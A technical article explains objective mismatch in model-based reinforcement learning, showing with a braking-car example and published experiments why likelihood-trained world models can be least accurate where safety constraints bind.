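# Objective mismatch between likelihood-trained world models and safe control

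## Learned dynamics models, likelihood training and constraints

In model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns to predict the effects of its actions and uses those predictions to decide how to act. It makes them with a dynamics model, or world model, which is a learned function that takes the current state of a system and a proposed action and returns the next state or a compressed version of it. Engineers usually train this model to predict well on average, but the program uses it to earn reward and, in many applications, to stay within safety limits. Objective mismatch is this difference between what the model is trained for and what it is used for. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, though engineers had met it before.

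The mismatch matters most where mistakes do harm. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 163 works, argues that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish that a system built on a world model is safe.

### A car and a wall

A car rolls toward a wall at 20 metres per second and has to stop before reaching it. Ten times a second, a controller reads the distance and speed and sets the brakes. The state $s$ is that pair of readings. The action $a$ is the deceleration the controller commands, from zero to the brakes' maximum of 8 metres per second squared. A policy $\pi$ assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action. Wind and road surface vary a little, so the true dynamics $p(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability of each possible next state $s'$.

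The reward $r(s,a)$ is a number that the designer attaches to each step. Suppose the designer wants the car parked close to the wall, and soon, and so deducts a point per step for every metre still to go. The return of a policy is its expected total reward,

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. States, actions, dynamics and reward together form a Markov decision process, "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action.

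A value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ onward under policy $\pi$. Computing it directly would mean following every possible future to its end. The Bellman operator replaces that with a single step of lookahead. It takes any guess $f$ about how good each state is, and produces a new guess:

$$(\mathcal{T}^\pi f)(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\; s' \sim p}\big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma f(s') \,\big].$$

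Repeated application brings any starting guess toward $V^\pi$, and $V^\pi$ itself passes through the operator unchanged. A model-based learner does not know $p$, so it computes the same expression with learned approximations of the reward and dynamics, as *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lays out. (Value equivalence, which gives that paper its title, asks only that the model get these updates right.)

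### Adding a safety limit

The reward above is flawed because the quickest way to bring the distance to zero is to hit the wall without braking. A designer could subtract a penalty for crashing, but would have to guess how large to make it. The alternative is to keep safety out of the reward and state it as a constraint.

That is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, take the framework from Altman's work of 1999 and define it by adding to the ordinary problem one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. For the car one cost is enough: $c(s,a)$ is 1 on the step in which the car touches the wall and 0 otherwise. With $J_c(\pi)$ for the expected cumulative cost and $d$ for the budget, the problem is

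$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

A crash ends the run, so without discounting $J_c$ is the probability of a crash, and $d = 0.001$ allows one crash in a thousand approaches. The limit applies to an average over runs, so it does not guarantee that any particular run is safe.

Cost has the same mathematical form as reward, so it has its own value function and Bellman operator, with $c$ in place of $r$. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 25 metres to stop under full braking (speed squared over twice the deceleration). The cost value is therefore close to 1 at 24 metres under any policy, while at 40 metres it depends entirely on the policy.

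A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ turns the constrained problem back into one with a single objective:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_\pi\;\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

For any fixed $\lambda$, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \lambda c$, and *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) updates the policy this way. The multiplier $\lambda$ then rises if the policy is over budget and falls if it is under. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned price of constraint violation. If the car's multiplier starts at zero, the policy drives into the wall. The multiplier then rises and the policy brakes earlier, until the crash rate comes down to the budget. The crash rate stays there because every metre of delay in braking earns reward. The constraint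 is therefore binding, meaning that the best policy meets it with no slack.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed that the usual update to the Lagrange multiplier only adds up past violations, so the multiplier lags behind the behaviour it is meant to correct and both can oscillate throughout training. They reduced the oscillation by making the multiplier also respond to the current violation and its trend. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists slow progress and sensitivity to step sizes among the weaknesses of the basic method.

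When a learned model predicts the costs, the optimizer can satisfy the constraint perfectly while the real car crashes, and no tuning of the multiplier removes this difficulty. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) formulates the CMDP inside the world model. It computes both the return and the cost from imagined trajectories, so the constraint limits imagined cost. The variant that combines online planning with a multiplier adjusts the multiplier using real episode costs, but only after the car has made the run. The same formulation has since been applied to robots that act on camera images and written instructions. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains such policies on imagined trajectories with a collision cost, and counts a run as a safe success only if the robot finishes the task without incurring any of that cost.

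### Fitting the model by likelihood

The model $p_\theta(s' \mid s,a)$ has adjustable parameters $\theta$, typically the weights of a neural network. The data are $N$ recorded transitions, each a state, an action and the state that followed. Maximum-likelihood training picks the parameters that make the recorded next states most probable:

$$\max_\theta\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(s_i' \mid s_i, a_i).$$

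Suppose the model predicts a mean $\mu_\theta(s,a)$ and treats everything else as Gaussian noise with a fixed variance $\sigma^2$ in each of the $k$ state variables. The log-probability of one transition is then

$$\log p_\theta(s' \mid s,a) = -\frac{\lVert s' - \mu_\theta(s,a)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{k}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2).$$

The last term does not contain $\theta$, and $\sigma^2$ only rescales the first. Maximizing the likelihood therefore means minimizing the mean squared error between predicted and recorded next states.

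Many systems let the network predict the variance too. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) do this in PETS, a method described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. Their loss divides each squared error by the predicted variance, so errors count for less where the model predicts more noise, and it adds a penalty for predicting a large variance. They also train several such networks on resampled copies of the data. The networks disagree where data are scarce, and their disagreement serves as a measure of what the model has not learned.

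Likelihood became the default training objective because a model that is accurate wherever a policy goes also gives an accurate estimate of that policy's return. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) traces this justification to the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002.

This practice has continued. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) describes how the designers of PETS and of the line of world models from PlaNet to DreamerV3 also train their models by prediction likelihood and judge them by task performance.

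### Planning with the model

A planner searches over actions inside the model, most commonly through model predictive control. At each time step, the planner looks for a good sequence of actions over a limited horizon, the controller executes only the first, and the search restarts from the new state. Replanning lets the controller correct for small prediction errors as they appear.

For the search itself PETS uses the cross-entropy method, as does PlaNet, the agent of Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*. Applied to the car with PlaNet's settings, it would run as follows:

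1. Draw 1,000 random braking sequences, each 12 steps long, from a broad Gaussian distribution.
2. Roll each sequence forward through the model and add up the predicted reward.
3. Keep the best 100, and refit the mean and spread of the distribution to them.
4. Repeat for ten rounds, then apply the first action of the final mean.

That comes to about 120,000 one-step predictions for one braking action. The search also selects whatever the model scores highest, even when the high score comes from a model error.

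A planner can take costs into account at the third step. The one that Huang and colleagues use ranks all candidates by lowest predicted cost if too few have a predicted cost under the limit. If enough do, it keeps only those and, in the basic version, ranks them by reward. The horizon also matters, because in twelve steps of a tenth of a second the car travels 24 metres, one metre less than it needs to stop. A planner with that horizon would not predict a crash from coasting until the crash was unavoidable. Engineers either lengthen the horizon or add a value function at the last imagined state to estimate what comes after it. Huang and colleagues learn one value function for reward and another for cost.

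Model fitting and planning alternate. PETS begins with one trial under a random controller, fits its networks, runs the next trial with the planner choosing the actions, adds the new transitions to the data and fits again. PlaNet starts from five random episodes and uses the planner to collect another after every 100 training updates, adding some noise to the actions for exploration. When Hafner and colleagues let the agent collect data with random actions only, it did worse on all six of their tasks, and they judged planned data collection necessary for three. But planned collection covers the state space unevenly, because the data concentrate along the trajectories the planner already tends to choose.

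PETS is a state-space model in the plain sense, since it predicts measurable quantities such as position and speed. A latent model starts from raw observations. If the car has only a camera, an encoder compresses the images into a list of numbers, and the dynamics model predicts how that list changes. PlaNet also predicts reward from the compressed state, so its planner can compare thousands of futures without generating images. (Confusingly, Hafner and colleagues call their latent architecture a "recurrent state-space model".) No number in the list is assigned to the distance to the wall, and the encoder isn't explicitly required to represent that distance at all. Wang and colleagues warn that a latent state may lose hazard information in compression or make it hard to audit. They define a world model broadly enough to include predicting safety cost alongside reward, and training on that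 prediction at least encourages the model to keep hazard information.

Some systems, such as the Dreamer models, use imagined trajectories to train a policy in advance instead of planning when they act. The policy can retain the dynamics model's errors after the model is no longer used.

### The two objectives side by side

Lambert and colleagues put the problem in a single line with two optimizations. In the notation used here, and with $H$ for the horizon, they are

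$$\text{Training: } \arg\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(s_i' \mid s_i,a_i) \qquad\quad \text{Control: } \arg\max_{a_{t:t+H}} \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta} \sum_{i=t}^{t+H} r(s_i,a_i).$$

The parameters $\theta$ appear in both expressions, but training fits them using only the first. Reward influences the model indirectly, through the data that the planner collects. A CMDP adds a third expression, the limit on expected cost, which is also absent from the training objective.

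Suppose the car's model has learned that full braking gives 8.8 metres per second squared when the true figure is 8. Over a tenth of a second, the predicted speed is off by 0.08 metres per second, which few engineers would notice in a validation score. But the model predicts that the car can stop in 22.7 metres, so a planner with a long enough horizon can wait until the wall is 23 metres away before braking. The car then hits the wall at about 5.7 metres per second, or 20 kilometres an hour. Replanning cannot prevent the crash, because the brakes are already fully on by the time the speed readings reveal the error. If the model instead puts full braking at 7.2, the mean squared error is the same, but the car brakes a little early. The next few readings show it slowing faster than predicted, so the controller eases off the brakes and loses a few points of reward.

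A perfect model would serve both objectives, so the mismatch would do no harm. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) states that global accuracy is sufficient for planning but not necessary, and that a model of finite capacity cannot achieve it. Such a model has to be more accurate in some places than in others. Lambert and colleagues, whose experiments found that likelihood and reward are not always correlated, point out that classical system identification could largely ignore this choice because it assumed practically unlimited data covering every state and action. Model-based reinforcement learning is meant to work with far less data, and under plain likelihood training the recorded data determine where the model's errors fall, regardless of where the safety constraints are.

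## Why a likelihood fit can be worst where constraints bind

Suppose the car from the braking example drives on a road that is usually dry. In 99% of its recordings, full braking slows it by 8 metres per second squared. In the other 1% there is ice, and full braking manages only 4. The model has a single constant for full braking, so it cannot tell the two surfaces apart. With Gaussian noise of fixed variance, maximum likelihood picks the constant with the lowest mean squared error, which is the average:

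$$0.99 \times 8 + 0.01 \times 4 = 7.96.$$

The mean squared error of this fit is 0.158. The model predicts that a car travelling at 20 metres per second will stop in 25.1 metres. That is within about 13 centimetres of the actual distance on dry road, but on ice the car needs 50 metres. The table compares the fit with two other constants, assuming that the planner starts full braking at the last moment its model allows.

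| Constant in the model | Mean squared error | Braking starts | Earlier than needed on dry road | Speed at the wall on ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.96 | 0.158 | 25.1 m | 0.1 m | 14.1 m/s |
| 6 | 4.00 | 33.3 m | 8.3 m | 11.5 m/s |
| 4 | 15.84 | 50 m | 25 m | 0 m/s |

The constant 4 has 100 times the error of the likelihood fit, but it is the only one of the three that never hits the wall. It does brake needlessly early on every dry approach. If one approach in a hundred is icy from start to finish, the likelihood fit crashes in 1% of runs, ten times the budget of 0.001.

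### A model class that leaves out the truth

The one-constant model is misspecified, since no single value reproduces both surfaces. The fit is still 7.96 after a million recordings, so collecting more data does not help. In *Reinforcement learning with misspecified model classes*, Joseph, Geramifard and colleagues (2013) made the general point that the model with the least prediction error may not lead to the best policy, even with unlimited data and computation.

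The gap between the truly optimal policy and the learned policy has two parts. Representational bias is the gap between the truly optimal policy and the best policy that any model in the class can produce. Learning bias is the gap between that best policy and the one the learner ends up with. For a car that must not crash, early braking on dry road is representational bias, because a controller that could detect ice would brake later. The crash on ice is learning bias, because the class contained a safer constant that the training criterion did not select.

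Joseph and colleagues compared maximum likelihood with a search for the model whose policy had the highest estimated return. The search often did better, on two simulated benchmarks and on a real plate that had to balance in flowing water. *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation* (2021) rules out a shortage of data as the explanation by using exact calculations instead of samples on a small decision problem. The experiment restricted the model class in steps by tightening a bound on the size of the parameters. When capacity was limited, a model trained directly for return outperformed the likelihood model.

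Neither result concerns a separate safety cost, but the mechanism does not depend on what the second objective is. (*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* also proves that a likelihood fit can miss a model in the class that would have given correct Bellman updates.)

### Averaging over the recorded data

If the car has an ice sensor and the model has a second constant for ice, the model class contains the truth, and likelihood training recovers both 8 and 4 with enough data. But the loss still weights each surface by its share of the recordings, so an error of 1 metre per second squared on ice adds about as much to the average as an error of 0.1 on dry road. The dry-road error shifts the predicted stopping distance by about 30 centimetres, while predicting 5 instead of 4 on ice makes it 10 metres too short.

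Small samples make this worse. Only ten or so of 1,000 recordings come from ice, so with equal noise the standard error of the ice constant is about ten times that of the dry one. A model of crash cost learned from the same recordings has the same imbalance in its data. The controller can add to the problem, because a policy that avoids ice yields no new data about it. When Lambert and colleagues trained models of a simulated cart and pole only on data that a planner had collected, the models' error on a grid covering the whole state space grew rapidly during training.

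Rebalancing the data helps only if the model can fit dry and icy roads separately. With equal shares of dry and icy recordings, the one-constant model fits a value of 6, and the car still hits the wall at 11.5 metres per second. Any dry data keeps the constant above 4, the correct value for ice.

### Capacity spent on scenery

A model that predicts camera images has thousands of outputs, most of which are irrelevant to braking. In a 64-by-64-pixel image, a patch of ice covering 40 pixels accounts for about 1% of the terms in an unweighted reconstruction loss. A billboard may account for many more, and a network of limited size can lower its loss by learning the billboard first.

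Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024), in *Policy-shaped prediction*, built an extreme version of this problem. They placed simulated robots in front of 2,500 backgrounds, each a grid of randomly coloured cells. The elapsed time and the robot's previous action determined which background appeared, so a model could predict the background perfectly, but doing so did not help with control. DreamerV3 learned to reproduce the backgrounds very well, but the robot was blurred or missing in its images, especially in positions where the outcome of a movement was uncertain.

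On a running task, its average score over three runs fell from 521 on the ordinary background to 158. On a task that requires a one-legged robot to stand, it fell from 867 to 4.6. Three other model-based methods designed to cope with distractions also scored below 5 on the standing task. A model-free agent, DrQv2, fell less on the running task, from 736 to 565. It learns its image encoder as part of the policy, so the encoder has no separate prediction target.

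Three runs per task is a small sample, and the scores measure only reward. Still, the harm came from detail that the models could predict, and Hutson and colleagues found unpredictable backgrounds less damaging. A low prediction loss therefore does not show that a model represents the hazard, because the loss may be low only because the model has learned the background.

### Scaling errors by predicted noise

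Dividing each squared error by a predicted variance, as PETS does, makes sense when the variance measures real randomness, such as gusts of wind. Early in training, though, a network also predicts a large variance wherever it has not yet learned the mean. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, showed how this can stall learning. For a true value $y$, a predicted mean $\hat\mu$ and a predicted variance $\hat\sigma^2$, the gradient with respect to the mean is

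$$\frac{\hat\mu - y}{\hat\sigma^2}.$$

If the predicted variance matches the squared error, the size of this expression is one over the error. For example, a model might be wrong by 0.1 on dry road and by 4 on ice, with matching variances of 0.01 and 16. Each dry recording then has a gradient of 10 and each icy one a gradient of 0.25. Under plain squared error, an icy recording would have 40 times the influence of a dry one. Dividing by the variance instead gives each dry recording 40 times the influence of an icy one, and there are also 99 dry recordings for every icy one.

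Seitzer and colleagues found that a network trained with the likelihood loss on a sine curve with very little noise still had a poor fit after 10 million updates. A network trained on squared error reached the best fit in 100,000. On recordings of a sliding object, the likelihood-trained network fitted the easy transitions closely but effectively failed to fit a fraction of the rest. The researchers found that these poorly fitted transitions were the most important ones to model, because they captured the non-trivial physical interactions. The network's root mean squared error on test data was 0.0192, against 0.0068 for a network trained on squared error.

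The large variance can alert the planner to risk, but a per-step variance understates a hazard that persists. If the one-constant model also fits a variance, its standard deviation is 0.4. When the planner draws independent noise at each of the 25 steps of a dry stop, the average deceleration has a standard deviation of only 0.08. The model treats ice as a brief disturbance that the next step may undo, but ice lasts for the whole stop.

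### Small errors at a binding constraint

A small model error matters more at a constraint than at an ordinary optimum. Suppose a planner chooses a number $a$ to maximize the reward $-(a-\theta)^2$, where $\theta$ is a property of the world that the model estimates as $\theta + \varepsilon$. The planner chooses $a = \theta + \varepsilon$, which reduces the reward by $\varepsilon^2$, so an error of 0.01 reduces it by 0.0001. Small errors in either direction barely lower the reward because its curve is flat at the peak.

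Now let the reward be $a$ itself, with the limit $a \le \theta$. The best choice is exactly $\theta$, where the constraint binds. The planner again chooses $\theta + \varepsilon$, and when $\varepsilon$ is positive it exceeds the limit by $\varepsilon$. An error of 0.01 gives a violation of 0.01, a hundred times the loss in the first problem. If the cost is an indicator, 1 for any violation and 0 otherwise, it jumps from 0 to 1 however small the error. In general, with $J$ for a smooth reward at its peak $a^*$ and $g$ for the amount by which an action exceeds a binding limit,

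$$J(a^*+\varepsilon) \approx J(a^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}J''(a^*)\,\varepsilon^2, \qquad g(a^*+\varepsilon) \approx g'(a^*)\,\varepsilon.$$

The peak $a^*$ is unconstrained in the first expression, but in the second it lies on the limit, where $g$ is zero and usually has a nonzero slope.

A combined score of reward minus penalty can hide the violation. In the constrained problem, the correct Lagrange multiplier is 1, so the planner's penalty of $\varepsilon$ exactly cancels its extra reward of $\varepsilon$. An engineer who watched only the combined score would see no change.

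Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved the second-order result for a standard control problem with linear dynamics and a controller that minimizes a quadratic penalty on states and actions. They analysed certainty equivalence, which means fitting a model and then designing the controller as if the model were exact. If the parameters are wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the extra penalty is at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2$. The bound for an earlier robust controller was proportional to $\varepsilon$, though that controller was guaranteed to be stable under larger errors.

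For nonlinear systems, *Optimal Exploration for Model-Based RL in Nonlinear Systems* (2023) and *Active Learning for Control-Oriented Identification of Nonlinear Systems* (2024) derive a similar leading term under smoothness assumptions. This term is the squared parameter error weighted by the model-task Hessian, a matrix that measures how much each parameter matters to the controller.

Mania and colleagues solved a problem with no limits on states or actions, so their result does not carry over to a binding constraint. The difference also affects how much data an engineer needs, because parameter error typically shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples. Reducing the second-order loss a hundredfold therefore takes about 100 times the data, while the same reduction in a first-order violation takes 10,000 times.

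On the dry road, overestimating a braking deceleration of $b$ by $\varepsilon$ makes a car that starts at speed $v$ hit the wall at

$$v\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{b+\varepsilon}}.$$

With $v=20$ and $b=8$, an error of 0.1 causes an impact with the wall at 2.2 metres per second. Impact speed grows roughly with the square root of the error, so an error 100 times smaller still causes an impact at about a tenth of that speed.

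Randomness smooths out the jump in the crash rate, but the rate still rises steeply. Suppose the real stopping distance varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Limiting crashes to one in a thousand runs then requires a margin of 31 centimetres. If the model overestimates braking strength by 0.4%, it underestimates the stopping distance by 10 centimetres, and the true margin falls to 21 centimetres. The crash rate becomes 1.8%, which is 18 times the limit.

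### When likelihood is enough

The case for likelihood training is strong. If the model class contains the true dynamics and there is enough data covering every relevant state and action, the fit recovers those dynamics and the mismatch disappears. The same model can also be used for a new task or a tighter constraint without retraining.

The data need not even resemble the states in which the controller will work. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, studied prediction when the inputs change between training and use but the relation between input and output stays fixed. With a correct parametric class and some regularity conditions, they proved that no method beats plain maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. The excess prediction loss is of order

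$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\big)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of samples and the two matrices measure how much information about the parameters a typical sample carries, $\mathcal{I}_S$ in training and $\mathcal{I}_T$ in use. For the car with an ice sensor and two constants, training on 1% ice and then driving only on ice makes the trace 100. The engineer needs 100 times as many samples as if all of them came from ice, and no cleverer loss would remove more than a constant factor of that. If the recordings contain no ice at all, $\mathcal{I}_S$ has no inverse and the guarantee disappears.

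Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021) found in *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems* that, for correctly specified linear systems and smooth losses, fitting a model by least squares and designing the controller as if that model were exact is optimal up to constant factors. Any larger improvement has to come from choosing which data to collect. The result requires the loss to be three times differentiable, and a loss that only records whether the system crashed is not.

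Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are expressive enough to make the correct-class assumption approximately true, which is plausible for average prediction. But their analysis also shows that, when the class is misspecified, plain likelihood can converge to the wrong answer where likelihood weighted toward the conditions of use does not. The weighting works only if someone knows those conditions. The one-constant model learns 4 when weighted toward ice alone, but returns to 7.96 when weighted toward the real mixture of roads.

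An approximately correct model also gives little formal assurance about a tight cost budget. Wei and colleagues cite a bound on the gap between predicted and real return, which applies equally to cost. With $\epsilon_m$ for the model's average error on the recorded data (measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence), $\epsilon_\pi$ for the largest divergence between the new policy and the one that collected the data, and $c_{\max}$ for the largest cost in one step, it reads

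$$\big|\hat J_c(\pi) - J_c(\pi)\big| \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma\, c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\sqrt{\epsilon_m} + 2\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}\Big).$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a largest cost of 1 and an unchanged policy, the factor in front is about 14,000, so guaranteeing the predicted crash cost to within 0.001 would require a model error of about $5 \times 10^{-15}$. The bound covers the worst case and is looser than necessary for a crash that can happen only once per run, so real models may do far better, but the bound cannot guarantee that they do.

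In practice, each of these conditions can easily fail. A camera may not show black ice, and then no network of any size can predict the right deceleration for each surface from its inputs. Engineers cannot freely collect crash data, and a competent controller avoids the states where crashes happen. Training can also fail when the model class and data are adequate. In Seitzer and colleagues' sine-curve example, the true curve minimized the likelihood loss, but the network did not converge to it.

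## Measured links between prediction accuracy and control performance

Engineers usually choose the trained model with the lowest validation loss, the prediction loss on held-out recordings, assuming that it will also control best. Lambert and colleagues ran the first systematic test of this assumption. They trained 1,000 PETS models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They then ran a planner with each model for ten trials and compared the average reward with the model's log-likelihood.

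They measured likelihood on expert trajectories, on trajectories that the planner had collected, and on points spread across the whole state space. The correlations with reward were:

| Recordings used to measure likelihood | Cart and pole | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert trajectories | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Collected by the planner | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Spread across the state space | −0.06 | 0.19 |

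On the cart and pole, the link was visible on expert data, weaker on the planner's data and absent on grid data. Lambert and colleagues describe this weakening as a general trend, but the half-cheetah's correlation was close to zero on expert data and strongest on the planner's data. They relate the expert result to a failure in early trials from which the robot could not recover. This failure split the models into two clusters, which a single correlation coefficient describes poorly.

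Even the highest correlation, 0.59, is modest. If it is an ordinary linear correlation, it leaves about two thirds of the variation in reward unexplained. Some of the correlation may also arise because models from later trials are trained on more data, and so tend to do better on both prediction and reward.

Validation loss was also a poor guide to when to stop training. For 50 cart-and-pole models of each type, Lambert and colleagues re-ran the controller after every epoch, or pass through the data. The probabilistic models' reward peaked well before their validation loss reached its minimum, and the loss was still falling slowly after 500 epochs. Validating on the planner's own trajectories would have given some warning, because the error on those trajectories started to rise before the reward fell. Lambert and colleagues also found that likelihood correlated slightly better with reward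 when they computed it over whole trajectories instead of batches of shuffled transitions, where one outlier can dominate the loss.

### Same prediction error, different controllers

Lambert and colleagues also tested how much a single model's reward could fall without lowering its likelihood, which a weak correlation across many models does not show. They took a cart-and-pole model with a reward of 176, where the maximum is about 180, and altered only its last layer, which holds about 1% of its parameters. An optimizer searched for changes that lowered the reward, with a large penalty for any drop in validation likelihood. The reward fell to 98 over five trials, while the likelihood slightly improved. The planned actions looked much the same, apart from a peak at the 25th step.

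The search was adversarial, so it does not measure how often ordinary training produces such a model. But Lambert and colleagues also found half-cheetah models from ordinary training that had similar likelihoods and extremely different rewards. They plotted the actions the planner chose with these models but saw no clear reason for the difference in reward.

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built a small world in which they could control where prediction errors occurred. An agent on an eight-by-eight grid has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal within 60 steps. Twelve numbers describe the state, and six matter to the task: the coordinates of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six are two on-off signals and the coordinates of two distractors.

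Their measure, decision-relevant prediction error, runs the model and the real world side by side for $H = 10$ steps under the same actions and averages the weighted squared error:

$$\text{DRPE} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{j} w_j\,(\hat s_{t,j}-s_{t,j})^2\Big].$$

The weight $w_j$ is the average change in the optimal value when only variable $j$ changes, scaled so that the weights add up to 1. It is zero for all six irrelevant variables. If all twelve variables have the same weight, the formula gives total error.

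Wang, Fan and Huang tested 55 models with a common planner. Forty-eight used the true dynamics with random noise added after each step, combining eight noise levels on the relevant variables with six on the irrelevant ones. The other seven were neural networks. The rank correlation between error and success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for decision-relevant error, where −1 would mean that more error always meant less success. Two of the noisy models had nearly equal total errors (0.151 and 0.152), but the agent reached the goal in 97% of runs with the first, which had noise only on irrelevant variables, and in 37% with the second.

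Part of this result follows from the design, as Wang, Fan and Huang acknowledge. The planner reads only the six relevant variables, so noise in other variables cannot affect it. The weak correlation between total error and success also depends on which models they included. At any fixed level of irrelevant noise, total error rises steadily with relevant noise and would have ranked the models almost perfectly. It ranked the full set poorly because irrelevant noise varied enough to move total error from 0.02 to 1.86 without changing success. Its reliability in practice therefore depends on how much real models differ in their errors on irrelevant detail, and the results for robots in front of coloured backgrounds suggest that they can differ a lot.

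Success stayed at 97% until the noise on the relevant variables exceeded 0.1 of a grid cell, then fell to 69% at 0.25 and 37% at 0.35. The planner tolerates small errors because it rounds positions to the nearest cell, which gives it a margin for error that a car braking at the last possible moment doesn't have.

### A rare event inside a small average

The seven neural networks were harder to rank. Wang, Fan and Huang varied the amount of data and the weighting of the training loss, and trained each version five times:

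| Weighting of the training loss | Transitions | Success | Total error | Decision-relevant error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20,000 | 75% | 0.145 | 0.076 |
| More on key and door events | 20,000 | 79% | 0.128 | 0.043 |
| Less on relevant variables | 20,000 | 40% | 0.168 | 0.105 |
| More on relevant variables | 20,000 | 35% | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Relevant variables only | 20,000 | 4% | 0.102 | 0.011 |
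| Equal | 12,000 | 70% | 0.355 | 0.383 |
| Equal | 4,000 | 47% | 0.187 | 0.125 |

Across the seven models, both error measures had a rank correlation of +0.43 with success. Models with higher error therefore tended to succeed more often, the opposite of what we would expect, though seven models are too few to say much. The network with the lowest error on both measures almost never reached the goal. It had learned only the relevant variables, and when the planner ran it forward, its predictions drifted away from anything in its training data. So decision-relevant error was a good measure for models whose errors were pure noise, but weighting the training loss the same way made the learned models worse.

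The network trained with extra weight on two events, picking up the key and opening the door, performed best. It beat equal weighting by only four percentage points, with standard errors of seven and three, so the gain could be chance. A separate experiment supports weighting events more strongly. Wang, Fan and Huang trained a network on 12,000 random moves, which seldom reach the key. At the moment of pickup, the network predicted a value of 0.19 for "carrying the key". The true value is 1, and opening the door requires at least 0.5. The network therefore predicted that every plan through the door would fail, so the agent wandered on the near side of the wall until time ran out and never reached the goal.

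Average errors did not reveal the problem. The network's mean squared error on the carrying variable was 0.070, slightly lower than a competent network's 0.080, because the test data seldom included a pickup either. At the pickup itself, the error was 0.67. A model that predicts crashes can fail in the same way if the recordings it is trained on contain few crashes, and its validation score will look fine if the held-out recordings contain equally few.

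Lambert and colleagues had tried a different weighting, by distance from an expert trajectory. With $d^*$ for the distance from a recorded transition to the nearest point of that trajectory, the weight is

$$\omega = c\,e^{-d^*},$$

where the constant $c$ makes the weight 1 on the trajectory itself. The companion website, *mbrl mismatch*, specifies ordinary Euclidean distance between combined states and actions. On the cart and pole, the weighting raised the average reward when the training set was small, but made results more variable when it was large. Models trained only on points very close to the expert trajectory did worse, because the planner's random search strayed off the trajectory to states that they had never seen. The method also needs an expert trajectory in advance, which makes it impractical for most new tasks, as Lambert and colleagues point out.

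Neither experiment included a constraint, and the expert weighting could make violations less likely or more likely. If the expert driver brakes at the last safe moment on dry road, the recordings include states close to the limit, so the model would be accurate there. But if that driver never met ice, every icy recording lies far from the expert trajectory and influences the model even less than under plain likelihood. Lambert and colleagues also considered weighting by reward, which needs no expert. They expected this to work poorly because it favours states near the target over the path that leads there. The braking car's highest-reward states are next to the wall, but the decision that prevents a crash comes 25 metres earlier.

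### A new task that adds a hazard

Which prediction errors matter depends on the task. Wang, Fan and Huang added a second task to their grid, with two goals. One of the two on-off signals, previously irrelevant, now indicated which goal was real. The other goal was a hazard that ended the run with a reward of −1. They tested two models that were exact except for noise, which affected a different signal in each. Both had succeeded in 97% of runs in the original task. In the new task, the model with noise on the irrelevant signal still succeeded 97% of the time, but the model with noise on the signal identifying the real goal succeeded only 82% of the time. Of that model's 240 runs, 35 ended in the hazard and 8 ran out of time.

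The model that led the agent into the hazard had a lower total error than the other model, 0.310 against 0.333. But its decision-relevant error, with weights recalculated for the new task, was 0.214, while the other model's was zero. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring safety. If each hazard counted as one unit of constraint cost, the average cost would be about 0.15 per run. Wang, Fan and Huang treated the hazard as negative reward, so the planner had no separate limit on it.

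Lambert and colleagues had seen a milder effect of the same kind. When they reused cart-and-pole models with new target positions for the cart, performance fell as the target moved away from the centre, where most of the training data lay.

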